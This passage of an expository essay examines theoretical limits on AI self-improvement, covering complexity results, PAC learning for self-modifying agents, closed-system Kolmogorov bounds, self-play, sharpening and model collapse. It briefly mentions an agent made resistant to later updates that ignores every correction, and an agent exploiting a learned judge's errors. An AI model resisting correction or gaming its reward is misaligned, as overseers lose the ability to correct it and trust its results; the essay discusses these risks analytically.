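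Other hard problems are unaffected. The best exact methods for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new method to help. Whether P equals NP is still open. Fortnow believes settling it will take techniques that AI won't find on its own, though he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. If P does equal NP, Levin's search already finds solutions to NP problems, whenever they exist, in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, but its constant factor might make it too slow to be useful.

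The growth of worst-case running times is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve. A forecaster who had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue for slow self-improvement would have relied on a false assumption. Anyone who expected its refutation to speed up AI would also have been wrong, because no practical program became faster.

Two other long-standing conjectures were disproved the same month. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Theorists believed that no method could take substantially fewer than n² steps for n numbers. Gasarch's main evidence for this, in a note he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) but wrote two years earlier, was that many people had tried to find a faster method and failed. Aaronson reports that Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Josh Alman, with help from an Anthropic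 model, then found a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, this would save less than 2 per cent of the work, even if the new method's constant factor were no larger.

### A proven limit on matrix multiplication

Theorists can sometimes prove a limit without such assumptions, as in a recent result on matrix multiplication. Neural networks spend much of their running time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications of individual numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI found a method whose running time grows as n^2.25, and in November it proved that the exponent can't go lower for methods that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), such methods need at least n^2.25/2 multiplications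 or divisions.

For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, and no method of this sort can use fewer than 500 million. A better method could therefore save at most a factor of 2,000, and a large constant in the new method could cancel the whole saving. The proof doesn't cover methods that work on the individual bits of the numbers. It also doesn't rule out that a researcher, human or AI, could design a network that needs fewer or smaller matrix multiplications, or one that learns as much from a shorter training run.

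## How much data a self-modifying learner needs

An AI system could also improve by learning more from the same data. Learning theory shows that this kind of improvement is limited in the worst case. For yes-or-no questions, a simple method needs almost as few examples as any method could, apart from a constant factor. But as with universal search, the constant can be large enough to leave a lot of room for improvement.

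### The PAC guarantee

The standard model is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner picks one rule from a class of yes-or-no rules. The class has a PAC guarantee if, for every margin ε and every risk of failure δ, there is a number of examples m(ε, δ) that is always enough. With that many examples, the error rate of the learner's rule exceeds the lowest in the class by at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The guarantee is "distribution-free", meaning that the same number works for every source of examples, provided that future cases come from that source too. (Valiant's version assumed that some rule in the class is always right.)

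The number of examples needed depends on the capacity of the class, as measured by its VC dimension. This dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. The earlier rules for spoiled fruit have a VC dimension of 1, because a cut-off can label any single temperature "spoiled" or "sound", but no cut-off labels 10 °C "spoiled" and 20 °C "sound". Rules that pick out a range between two temperatures have a VC dimension of 2.

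Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give the example of predicting heart attacks from measurements such as blood pressure and age. Suppose each rule sets a range for every measurement and predicts a heart attack if a patient falls within all of them. The VC dimension is then twice the number of measurements. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, shows that m examples are enough for VC dimension d if

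√(2/m) · (√(d(ln m + 1 − ln d)) + √(ln(2/δ))) ≤ ε.

The learner only has to choose the rule that makes the fewest errors on the examples. The formula gives these figures:

| Measurements | VC dimension | Margin above the best rule | Confidence | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 points | 99% | 62,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 points | 99% | 125,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 points | 99% | 222,000 |
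| 5 | 10 | 2.5 points | 99% | 560,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 points | 99.99% | 144,000 |

Extra confidence is cheap, but halving the margin takes more than four times as many examples.

Theorists have also proved lower limits on the number of examples needed. With five measurements, a 5-point margin and 99 per cent confidence, no method can guarantee success from 12 examples. The smallest sufficient number therefore lies between 13 and 125,000. An AI system that invented a better learning method could reduce the worst-case requirement by a factor of at most about 10,000.

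Learners need fewer examples if some rule in the class is always right, and halving the permitted error then only about doubles the number needed. Steve Hanneke found a method for this case in 2016 that needs the fewest examples possible, up to a constant factor, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023).

### Why no free lunch doesn't rule out general learners

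The no-free-lunch theorem states that no learner succeeds on every task. Suppose someone colours the backs of 2,000 numbered cards red or black, tossing a coin for each. A learner sees the backs of at most 1,000 cards and has to predict the rest. Whatever method it uses, it will get about half of the unseen cards wrong, so its average error over all the cards is at least 25 per cent. Because this is an average over all possible colourings, the learner's error must be at least 25 per cent on at least one of them. Another learner that assumed that colouring from the start would make no errors.

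A class with infinite VC dimension can label arbitrarily large sets of examples in every possible way. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe the general problem with such flexibility: "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." No finite number of examples is enough for such a class to learn every task, so it has no PAC guarantee.

The theorem would be a serious obstacle to general AI if the world were like the randomly coloured cards, but Sutherland points out that the world is not uniformly random and we know from experience that some kinds of rule work better than others. A learner that prefers those rules can do well on a huge range of real tasks and fail only on tasks that nobody meets. The theorem also applies to people, yet they can learn generally enough to do science.

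In 2024, Iris van Rooij and others used a related theorem to argue for a stronger conclusion, that anything like a human mind is astronomically unlikely to result from AI engineering in the next few decades because the learning problem is NP-hard. Sutherland replies that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, their theorem shows only that every fast learning algorithm fails on some tasks. Such an algorithm can still learn others, such as answering "banana please" to every question. The theorem doesn't settle whether human-like behaviour is one of the learnable tasks, and humans do somehow learn it.

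### Learners that change their own rules

The PAC guarantee assumes that the class of rules stays fixed. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider what happens when an agent can change this class, along with everything else about how it learns. They distinguish five kinds of change:

| What the agent changes | Example | Effect on the guarantee |
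|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | When to stop training | Can't restore a guarantee if the class has infinite VC dimension |
| Representation | Allowing more complicated rules | Can raise the VC dimension |
| Architecture | Adding layers or memory to a network | Can raise the VC dimension |
| Substrate | Moving to another computer | None, if both computers can run the same programs |
| Metacognition | How it chooses and approves changes | Determines which other changes happen |

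A learner that moves to a computer with a small fixed memory can lose the guarantee. Cut-offs on the whole numbers have a VC dimension of 1, but a learner with only 10 bits of memory can distinguish at most 1,024 of them, so it can't learn them all.

In this model, the agent modifies itself when it can prove that the change will immediately increase its utility, which can depend on how well it fits the data it already has. It resembles a short-sighted Gödel machine. Wang and colleagues combine all the rules the agent could come to use under this policy into one class. They prove that the agent keeps a distribution-free guarantee exactly when this class has finite VC dimension.

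The proof is short. If the combined class has finite VC dimension, the usual bound covers every rule the agent might end up with. If the VC dimension is infinite, the no-free-lunch argument applies. The theorem is therefore mostly a new application of a standard result.

The condition has to apply to the combined classes. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, stated it for each version of the agent separately. But if each version of the agent has only one rule, each has a VC dimension of 0, because a single rule can label any point in only one way. An agent that can look at its data and then switch to a version with any rule can still fit any data. The later version of the paper corrects this.

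An agent can consider many designs without needing much more data, as long as each design has limited capacity. Suppose it chooses among a million classes, each with a VC dimension of 10. Counting the ways the classes could label a set of points shows that the VC dimension of their union is at most 60.

### The polynomial example

Suppose an agent classifies points on a line using a polynomial, answering "yes" where the polynomial is positive. A degree-1 polynomial changes sign once, giving a single cut-off, while higher degrees allow more changes of sign. NTUA's *Nonuniform Learnability* (2018) gives the VC dimension of polynomials of degree n as n + 1. For a margin of 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, Sutherland's formula then requires about 39,000 examples at degree 1, 125,000 at degree 9 and 930,000 at degree 99.

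If the agent can keep raising the degree, no number of examples is enough for every degree it might reach. It also has a reason to keep raising the degree if it judges itself by its fit to the examples it has. A polynomial of degree 149 can perfectly fit any labels on 150 different points, even random labels, so the agent's score on those points would rise to 100 per cent even if its predictions about new points got worse.

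An agent that stays at degree 1 keeps its guarantee, but the guarantee is only that it will do nearly as well as the best cut-off. Suppose the right answer is "yes" in the middle third of the line and "no" elsewhere, and the points are evenly spread. The best cut-off is then wrong a third of the time, however much data the agent has. A polynomial of degree 2 could get every point right, so refusing to increase capacity can be the worse choice.

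The class of all polynomials also has a weaker guarantee, called nonuniform learnability. The number of examples needed may depend on the rule the learner has to match, so matching a degree-3 polynomial may take fewer examples than matching one of degree 99. A learner can achieve this by penalising complicated rules and reducing the penalty as data accumulate. *Understanding Machine Learning III* adds that the theoretical bound is pessimistic if the best polynomial has a low degree, because the learner will then soon do as well as any rule in the class.

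An agent that can reach polynomials of every degree loses the PAC guarantee, but it may still learn well if it is careful about when to raise the degree.

### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a way for an agent to keep the guarantee while it changes itself. Under their Two-Gate rule, the agent sets aside some validation examples that it doesn't train on, and accepts a change only if it meets two conditions:

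- **Validation:** the error rate on the validation examples falls by at least 2ε_V + τ. Here ε_V allows for chance errors in the measurement, and τ is the real improvement the agent wants.
- **Capacity:** the new version's rules all belong to a family, fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K(m), where m is the number of training examples.

Suppose ε_V is 2 percentage points and τ is 1 point. The agent then accepts a change only if the measured error falls by at least 5 points. Chance could make the old version look up to 2 points worse than it is and the new one up to 2 points better, so with high probability every accepted change lowers the true error by at least 1 point. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30 per cent and the best rule in the family has 10 per cent, it can accept at most 20 changes.

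No certifier can be perfect, but the Two-Gate rule avoids this problem by rejecting many real improvements, including any that are too small to measure reliably. Detecting smaller improvements takes more validation data, since halving ε_V requires about four times as many examples. The guarantee fails if the agent can rewrite the rule, unless every permitted rewrite preserves the limit on capacity.

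The 2025 version of the paper tested the rule on polynomials up to degree 30, with 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and 1,000 test examples. An agent that accepted any increase in capacity that didn't worsen its fit to the training data ended with a test error of 40.9 per cent, compared with 35.0 per cent for the Two-Gate agent. Wang and colleagues had flipped 35 per cent of the labels at random, so no rule could be expected to get much below 35 per cent error. The small training set and noisy labels were bound to favour the more cautious agent.

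The experiment also didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Wang and colleagues chose a constant that makes ε_V about 7.5 points. With 60 validation examples, the measured error of even one fixed rule would be off by more than this over a fifth of the time. The theorem requires the measured error to be within ε_V for every rule in the family at once, and they had set the permitted risk of failure at 5 per cent. The experiment is evidence that a cautious rule can prevent overfitting, but it doesn't test the guarantee. The 2026 version leaves out the experiment.

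### Losing the guarantee and still learning

If real AI systems needed a PAC guarantee, the theorem would be very useful to forecasters, because capacity could grow only as fast as the data allowed. In the 2025 version, Wang and colleagues suggested letting the capacity limit K(m) grow with the square root of the number of training examples, so a hundred times as much data would permit ten times the capacity.

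Current systems far exceed such a limit. For a common type of neural network with W adjustable numbers, the VC dimension is at most a constant times W log W. If all the constants are 1, ten trillion training examples permit a capacity of about 3 million, and the W log W bound reaches 3 million for a network with only about 250,000 adjustable numbers. Language models have billions of adjustable numbers. The Two-Gate rule would have rejected nearly all of these models, yet they work well on text they haven't seen.

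This is the same problem as with the earlier error bound of 18,500 per cent. The theorem correctly implies that there is some source of examples that such a network would fail to learn from, but real text evidently isn't such a source. The number of adjustable parameters also isn't a reliable guide to capacity. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class based on sin(θx) that has one adjustable parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension.

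Wang and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2025. They accepted that a single very large network may generalise well, but argued that an agent expanding itself hundreds of times accumulates risk that no helpful tendency of its training method can remove. Their evidence was the polynomial experiment, which seems far too small to support such a general claim. AI developers have enlarged their models for many years, and the models have mostly improved. But the developers tested each new model on fresh data, and an agent that relied only on its training score might do much worse.

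A change could do more harm if it raises an agent's performance now but makes the agent resistant to later updates. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses such agents. An agent like this might need very little capacity to ignore every correction.

Even if an agent keeps the PAC guarantee, the guarantee covers only cases from the same source as its training examples. An AI system that does research will move on to new problems and may change what data it collects. A forecaster therefore can't infer whether an agent will keep improving from whether it has the guarantee.

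### Benthall's case that data and hardware are the limit

Sebastian Benthall also used a theory of learning, but argued directly against an intelligence explosion. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

dI/dt = O/R.

Here I is intelligence, O is the effort that goes into increasing it, and R, which Bostrom calls "recalcitrance", is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the system works on itself, O rises with I. Suppose O = I, and intelligence starts at 1. If R stays at 10, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches about 22,000 after 100 units of time. If instead R = I + 9, growth starts at the same rate but never exceeds 1 per unit of time, and intelligence reaches only about 64. The forecast therefore depends on whether improvements get harder to find, and Benthall tries to answer this for prediction. The argument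 runs as follows:

1. Becoming more intelligent in some area includes becoming better at predicting it.
2. A system can predict better only by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions or getting better data.
3. Accuracy can't exceed a perfect calculation, and speed can't exceed what the hardware allows.
4. A system can't intelligently improve its starting assumptions without using data.
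5. So beyond some point, better prediction requires better hardware or data, and these depend on the system's surroundings.

Benthall represents prediction by Bayes' rule, P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H)/P(D), which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. P(H) is the starting probability, or prior. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 9 per cent of those who don't. A patient who tests positive has about a 9 per cent chance of having the disease. No algorithm can get a better answer from the same information, but a second positive result from an independent test would raise the chance to about 50 per cent.

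The PAC bounds give some support to the idea that improvement gets harder. Suppose a hospital collects 125,000 examples a year for the rules with five measurements. It can guarantee a margin of 5 points after one year, 2.5 points after about four and a half years, and 1.25 points after about 20 years.

Benthall concludes that an explosion through better algorithms alone faces prohibitive barriers, and that regulating data and hardware may matter more than the work of AI researchers. But he says the argument isn't decisive.

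### Which of Benthall's premises have weakened

Since 2015, developers have found algorithms that reach a given level of performance with far less computation. This is good evidence that AI systems were far from any limits on accuracy and speed, though it doesn't refute the claim that such limits exist. If a system would reach a limit only after becoming a million times more efficient, that limit wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion before then.

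Benthall treats the hardware's maximum speed as the limit on prediction speed, but it limits only how many steps a computer can take per second, not how many steps a prediction requires. A better algorithm may need a thousandth of the steps on the same computer. Accuracy may also always have room to improve, because a perfect calculation over every computable hypothesis would be Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out.

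The premise about starting assumptions is true by definition, because Benthall counts anything learned from data as data. This obscures an important way of improving, which is to learn better starting assumptions. When a language model learns a new task from its prompt, as Wyeth describes in *Paradigms for computation*, its training has given it better starting assumptions for that task. An AI system could similarly run experiments to find out which assumptions help its successors learn. In Benthall's terms this is still learning from data, but the data can come from inside a computer.

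The premise that data are needed has held up better. An algorithm that uses less computation can still need as many examples, and no algorithm can work out the result of the second medical test. It is less clear that needing data would prevent an explosion. Benthall lists the difficulty of getting more data as "unknown", and says only that an explosion would be less likely if useful data became harder to find as a system grew more intelligent. A more capable system might also design better experiments and build better instruments. Whether the need for data would prevent an explosion depends on how fast the system could do this and how much it could learn from data it already has.

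## What a system can gain without new information from outside

A closed system receives no information after it starts. It can compute indefinitely, but it can't read a new book, run an experiment or toss a coin. An AI company is never closed in this sense, though some of its work comes close, such as training a chess program using only games against itself. Kolmogorov complexity puts a strict limit on closed systems, and some writers have taken this to mean that such systems can't improve much.

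### A bound on complexity

Suppose a closed system starts as a program of k bits. As in Yudkowsky's example of an isolated system, running it for t steps can raise its complexity by little more than the length of the number t. With a code that Legg describes, the number takes at most log t + 2 log log t + 1 bits, using base-two logarithms. If a simulator that runs the program takes c bits, the state sₜ therefore satisfies

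K(sₜ) ≤ k + log t + 2 log log t + 1 + c.

Apart from the constant c, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second can add at most about 73 bits in its first second and another 26 in the rest of its first year.

By Legg's theorem, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of roughly n bits or more. If a closed system starts with k bits and turns into such a predictor, log t has to make up the difference, so t must be at least about 2^(n−k). Going from 1,000 bits to 1,100 takes at least about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, steps, which is 40,000 years on the same computer. (The smaller terms and the constants could change this figure a lot, but each further bit still roughly doubles the time.)

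Even these few bits come from outside the system. A program that only counts upwards will at some moment hold in memory exactly the number h that Legg's powerful predictor needs, but it can't detect that moment. Somebody would have to stop it at the right time, and the choice of time supplies the missing information. If the program itself determines when to stop and prints a successor, the successor's complexity is at most k plus a constant, however long the program ran. So a closed program that selects its own final successor can never guarantee much more than k bits of predictive power.

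Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, describes a similar result by Matt Mahoney, based on the number of versions instead of steps. The complexity of the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than log n. With Legg's code, the thousandth version is at most 18 bits more complex than the first, plus a constant, however long each version takes to write the next. Yampolskiy concludes that only a "very limited amount of knowledge gain" would be possible in practice.

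Mahoney's own definition of self-improvement allows a program to keep improving while its complexity grows very slowly. Roughly, a program has a goal if its output keeps scoring higher the longer it runs. It is self-improving if it can print a successor that scores higher, which can print another, and so on forever. Suppose the goal is to print a large number, and version n prints its running time plus n. Every version scores higher than the one before, although the versions' complexity grows only as log n.

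Nobody would call these programs intelligent. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) had asked for a model in which agents get no outside information about how to improve. Mahoney later conceded, in a message quoted in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), that the definition didn't distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program with a goal.

### Why complexity is a poor measure of ability

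Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* argues that the Earth is more complex than the universe that contains it, if complexity is measured by the length of the program needed to print something. A program that prints the whole history of the universe might need only the laws of physics, which could take as little as 500 bits. A program that prints only the Earth would have to be much longer, because it would also have to specify where in the universe the Earth is.

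Yudkowsky also imagines a program that runs an artificial evolution with 10⁴⁴ organisms, about as many as have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. The winner is no more complex than the program, but it might be far more capable than anything the programmer could have designed.

The argument against closed systems contains a logical mistake. Anything that can solve all problems up to a certain complexity must be complex itself, but it doesn't follow that a more complex system can solve more problems. Adding the results of a million coin tosses to a system raises its complexity by about a million bits without making it better at solving problems. If a system needs 100 particular bits to become a better predictor, 100 random bits have about one chance in 10³⁰ of being the right ones.

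Outside data removes the bound on complexity. A one-megabyte photograph can add as many as 8 million bits, which a closed program would need about 2^8,000,000 steps to match. A system can also learn things from data that it could never compute, such as last night's football scores. Yudkowsky argues that data helps much less with mathematics, because a system with enough computing power could simulate universes and learn from their inhabitants. Even if a light in the sky flashed the answers to the halting problem, they would help only a system that already trusted the light.

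K doesn't measure the time this computing takes. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that a new machine can run much faster than the old machine's simulation of it.

### What self-play adds

A simple game shows how a closed system can gain useful knowledge. Two players take turns removing one, two or three coins from a pile, and whoever takes the last coin wins. A program given only the rules plays against a copy of itself, starting from small piles. It soon learns to take everything when three or fewer coins are left. Once both copies play these endings well, the program always loses from four coins, because every move leaves its opponent with one, two or three. It then learns to leave four coins whenever it can, which wins from five, six or seven. The same process extends to larger piles. From 21 coins, for example, the winning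 move is to take one.

The program's strategy was implicit in the rules from the start, so its complexity has hardly changed. But a game that starts with 21 coins can be played in 223,317 different ways, and a player who had to check them all would be much slower than one who already knows what to do with each size of pile. Each lesson also depended on the earlier ones, because games that start with four coins are misleading if the players don't know how to finish from three.

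Self-play stops helping once the program plays perfectly from every pile. Chess has far too many positions for a program to reach that point. The program AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a learning algorithm, but no human games. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses these suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then makes the network imitate the search and predict the winner of each game, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

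AlphaZero became better than any human player. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where the information in its network came from, given that a deterministic process f can't add much Kolmogorov complexity: K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, but the trained network takes up megabytes. They answer that K assumes an observer with unlimited computing time, who could easily work out the network from the algorithm, whereas real observers need thousands of hours of computing to do so.

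They propose a measure for observers with limited time, called epiplexity. Among all the programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + the expected number of bits needed to describe the data with P's help.

The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, the structure that a limited observer can learn. The remaining bits are what still looks random. For example, a short program might produce a million digits from a secret 100-digit number. An observer with unlimited time could find the secret number and describe all the digits in a few hundred bits, but to any other observer the digits look random, with nothing to learn.

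Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight entries specifies a complete rule. They trained language models to predict a row 48 steps ahead:

| Rule | Remaining randomness | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low |
| 30 | High | Low |
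| 54 | Medium | High |

Rule 15 produces repetitive patterns that the models learned almost at once. Rule 30 is so chaotic that the models made no progress on it. They kept improving on rule 54 as they trained for longer. The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, so the amount of computation used to generate data is a poor guide to how much a learner will learn from it.

The order of the data matters too. In another experiment, two models learned from the same chess games, with the same information in a different order. One saw the final position first and then had to predict the moves that led to it, while the other saw the moves first. The first model learned more structure, because working backwards is harder.

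A closed system can therefore keep learning if its own computing produces patterns that it can almost predict. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* doesn't claim that the patterns will be useful. In chess they are useful because the rules also determine who wins.

### Language models that train on their own answers

Most questions that people ask language models have no such referee. But a model may be better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, and it can then use its own judgement for training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. They accept that it can't create information the model lacks. Sharpening makes the model usually give good answers that it would otherwise give only occasionally.

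They study a very simple kind of self-judgement, in which the model selects the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case. Suppose an answer starts with "A" 60 per cent of the time and with "B" 40 per cent of the time. "A" has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer starting with "A" has a probability of 6 per cent. "B" has one continuation with a probability of 90 per cent, so that complete answer has a probability of 36 per cent. A model that picks the most probable word at each step starts with "A" and therefore misses the most probable answer.

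In the simplest form of sharpening, the model writes many answers to each question, keeps the one it rates most probable, and trains on the answers it kept. If the best answer has a probability of 5 per cent, 100 attempts will miss it about 0.6 per cent of the time. If its probability is one in a million, the model needs about three million attempts for a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once.

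Huang and colleagues prove that a sampling requirement of this sort is unavoidable in the worst case for methods that only sample answers and look up their probabilities. If y*(x) is the best answer to question x and π(y*(x)|x) is the probability that the model gives it, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the average of 1/π(y*(x)|x) over questions. A few hard questions can account for most of this average. If the probability is 50 per cent for four questions in five and 0.1 per cent for the fifth, the average is about 202, and the hard question contributes 200 of that. A method that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes need fewer samples, but only if the model's possible behaviours have a helpful structure.

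In experiments with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat picking the most likely word at each step. Training on the chosen answers also helped, so the model could keep some of the benefit without writing 50 answers every time.

Sharpening is limited because it trains the model towards answers the original model already prefers. If the original model prefers a wrong answer, sharpening makes it give that answer more reliably. Once the model nearly always gives its preferred answer, a second round with the same standard adds almost nothing. To keep improving, the model also has to become a better judge or find new questions.

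### Schaul's conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, is more optimistic about closed systems. An outside observer has some standard for the agent's performance but can't communicate with the system. Schaul claims that the agent can master any desired ability under three conditions:

- **Feedback:** something inside the system must judge the agent's behaviour in a way that stays in line with the observer's standard.
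- **Coverage:** the agent must keep producing varied enough experience to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** the system must have enough computing power and memory.

Schaul calls the process "Socratic learning" when the agent works in language and its outputs can become its inputs. In one example, a closed system contains an agent, a proof checker and a list of unproved mathematical statements. The agent gets a reward for each new proof, and can propose intermediate results and use them later. The observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. As the agent accumulates results, it might eventually find that proof without outside help.

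Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a proof checker doesn't make mistakes that the agent can exploit. Schaul thinks that no current method of training language models provides good enough feedback for Socratic learning in general. People's preferences come from outside the system, and although a model trained to imitate them can be part of the system, the agent may learn to exploit the model's errors. Schaul suggests that the agent play many narrow language games, such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. The system would then need a judge to choose which games to play, though a less precise one.

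The claim that such an agent can master *any* ability needs a qualification, because the first two conditions require the system to contain whatever information the ability depends on. For example, a closed system can't learn last night's football scores, however well it reasons, because nothing inside it could provide correct feedback about them. Schaul also sets aside resources for most of the argument, on the grounds that computing power may keep growing. That is reasonable when asking what is possible in principle, but it leaves out most of what a forecaster needs to estimate speed.

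### Collapse and loss of variety

Systems that learn from their own output often fail Schaul's condition of coverage. Suppose a model can tell 100 equally likely stories, and each new model trains on 100 stories picked at random from the previous model's output. Any story that isn't picked disappears for good. On average, about 63 of the original stories remain after one generation, 27 after five, and 16 after ten. Eventually only one is left, and chance alone determines which one.

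Researchers call the real version of this problem model collapse. In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues cite two studies of it from 2024. In one, generative models got worse as each generation trained on the output of the last. The other found that even a tiny share of model-generated data can stop a larger training set from improving a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that collapse amounts to a fall in the complexity of the training data, and point out that it would affect even a system with perfect knowledge of itself.

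In the story example, also training each generation on the original 100 stories would let lost ones return. Another remedy is to check the output before training on it. A chess program can train on millions of its own games because the rules determine the result of each one. But checking alone doesn't preserve variety. Sharpening removes variety by design, so a sharpened model may write nearly the same answer 100 times, leaving little to choose between in the next round.

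Some loss is easy to mistake for improvement. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised draft literary translations across seven language pairs. The revisions were more fluent but not consistently more faithful to the original. They moved each draft towards the reviser's own style instead of correcting its particular mistakes.

Self-play, in which one copy of a language model sets tasks and another tries to solve them, has similar problems. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that such systems often improve quickly, then stall or get worse after a few rounds. In one system, the copy that set the tasks drifted towards trivial ones, such as finding a program that returns its input unchanged.

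Liu and colleagues ran small experiments with three kinds of programming task. The solver had to work out a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits given inputs and outputs. They estimated epiplexity from how the solver's errors fell during training. The solver had much more to learn from writing programs than from the other two tasks. Larger solvers extracted more structure from the same tasks up to a certain size, but beyond it they extracted less, perhaps because they could memorise the data.

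During repeated self-play, the amount to learn went up and down sharply instead of rising steadily. The solver got worse, and the tasks became less varied. These results fit the idea that a learner needs tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, but the experiments were small and epiplexity is a new measure. Finding such tasks may also take a lot of computation. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) notes that methods for choosing a good sequence of training data often depend on computationally intensive trial runs.

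Liu and colleagues recommend improving the copy of the model that sets tasks along with the copy that solves them, giving the model more capacity as it learns, and letting it look for outside information. They argue that outside information is necessary because a closed loop can use only what the model already contains. In the coin game, for example, a closed program can learn a great deal from a few rules, but only until it has learned everything there is to learn about the game. Current language models seem to stall long before reaching such a limit, so their failures are better evidence about present training methods than about the limits of closed systems.

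### Recursive metalearning

A self-improving learner should be able to use what it learns to learn other things faster. For example, someone who discovers that an unfamiliar language puts verbs at the end of sentences can predict where the next verb will be. A good linguist can also infer that words like "in" and "on" probably come after their nouns, because they usually do in such languages, and so needs fewer examples to learn the rest of the grammar.

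Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning, called recursive metalearning, for agents that can run programs and also hold beliefs about the results of programs they haven't run. Such an agent can learn by computing as well as by observing, so it can make progress even without new data.

Regret has to take this ability into account. An agent compared only with strategies that don't use its computer can do well without learning from computation. No realistic agent can match a strategy that already knows the result of every computation, and using that standard leads back to agents like AIXI. Kosoy's standard lies between these, comparing the agent with strategies based on patterns it could feasibly learn in the results of computations.

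In simplified form, let H be the set of hypotheses that the agent can learn, and let C(h) be the complexity of hypothesis h. Each h comes with a guide, which assigns weights to more specific versions of h that the agent might consider next. Let M(h) be a further hypothesis, which roughly states that the beliefs represented by this guide are true. The agent is recursively metalearning if it meets two conditions:

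1. Its regret is low enough when some hypothesis in H is true, with an allowance that may grow with that hypothesis's complexity.
2. For every h in H, M(h) is also in H, and C(M(h)) ≤ f(C(h)), where f grows slowly, for example as a polynomial.

In the language example, h is the rule about verbs, and its guide gives extra weight to grammars that put "in" after the noun. Under the second condition, the agent can learn the hypothesis M(h), and under the first, learning it isn't too hard. So if h is true, the agent can learn both to believe it and to use it in later learning.

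How much this guarantees depends on f. Suppose h has a complexity of 20 and f(c) = c + 10. Applying the condition repeatedly gives limits of 30, 40 and 50. If f(c) = c², which is also a polynomial, the limits are 400, 160,000 and 25.6 billion. An agent could satisfy the definition even if each further level of learning about learning were far more complex than the last.

Kosoy's definition also doesn't prove that any such agent exists. A proof would need a set of hypotheses large enough to contain M(h) for every h, but simple enough for an agent to learn with a realistic amount of computing. The definition leaves open what counts as "good enough" regret. It precisely describes something that many forecasters take for granted, but they can't yet use it to support their forecasts.

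### Whether mathematics runs out of things to learn

A closed system with no practical limit on time would still need something to learn about. It would soon learn all it could from the coin game, but it might never exhaust mathematics. The halting problem and Gödel's theorem suggest this, since they imply that no program can settle every mathematical question. But they don't rule out that the remaining facts are unrelated to each other.

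Kosoy has tried to state the idea precisely, using hypotheses about what programs print. Kosoy's first attempt was the claim that for every true hypothesis, there is a more specific true one that contains at least one more fact. This is correct but uninteresting, because one can always add another fact by hand.

The second attempt requires infinitely many more facts, but a single fact can supply them. For example, there are infinitely many programs of the form "if 2 + 2 = 4, print 0; otherwise run program number n", one for each n. A learner that memorises 2 + 2 = 4 can immediately give the correct output for all of them without having found any new pattern.

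In the third version, for every true hypothesis there is a more specific true one that the learner could not reach by only adding a finite set of observations to the first. Suppose a learner treats every sum of odd numbers as a separate fact. It could check that 1 + 3 = 4, that 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and a million more sums, and still be unable to predict the next. A learner that discovers that the first n odd numbers add up to n² can predict every such sum. The conjecture is that, however much a learner has understood, mathematics contains another pattern that it can't replace with a finite list of examples. Kosoy thinks this is very probably true but hasn't proved it.

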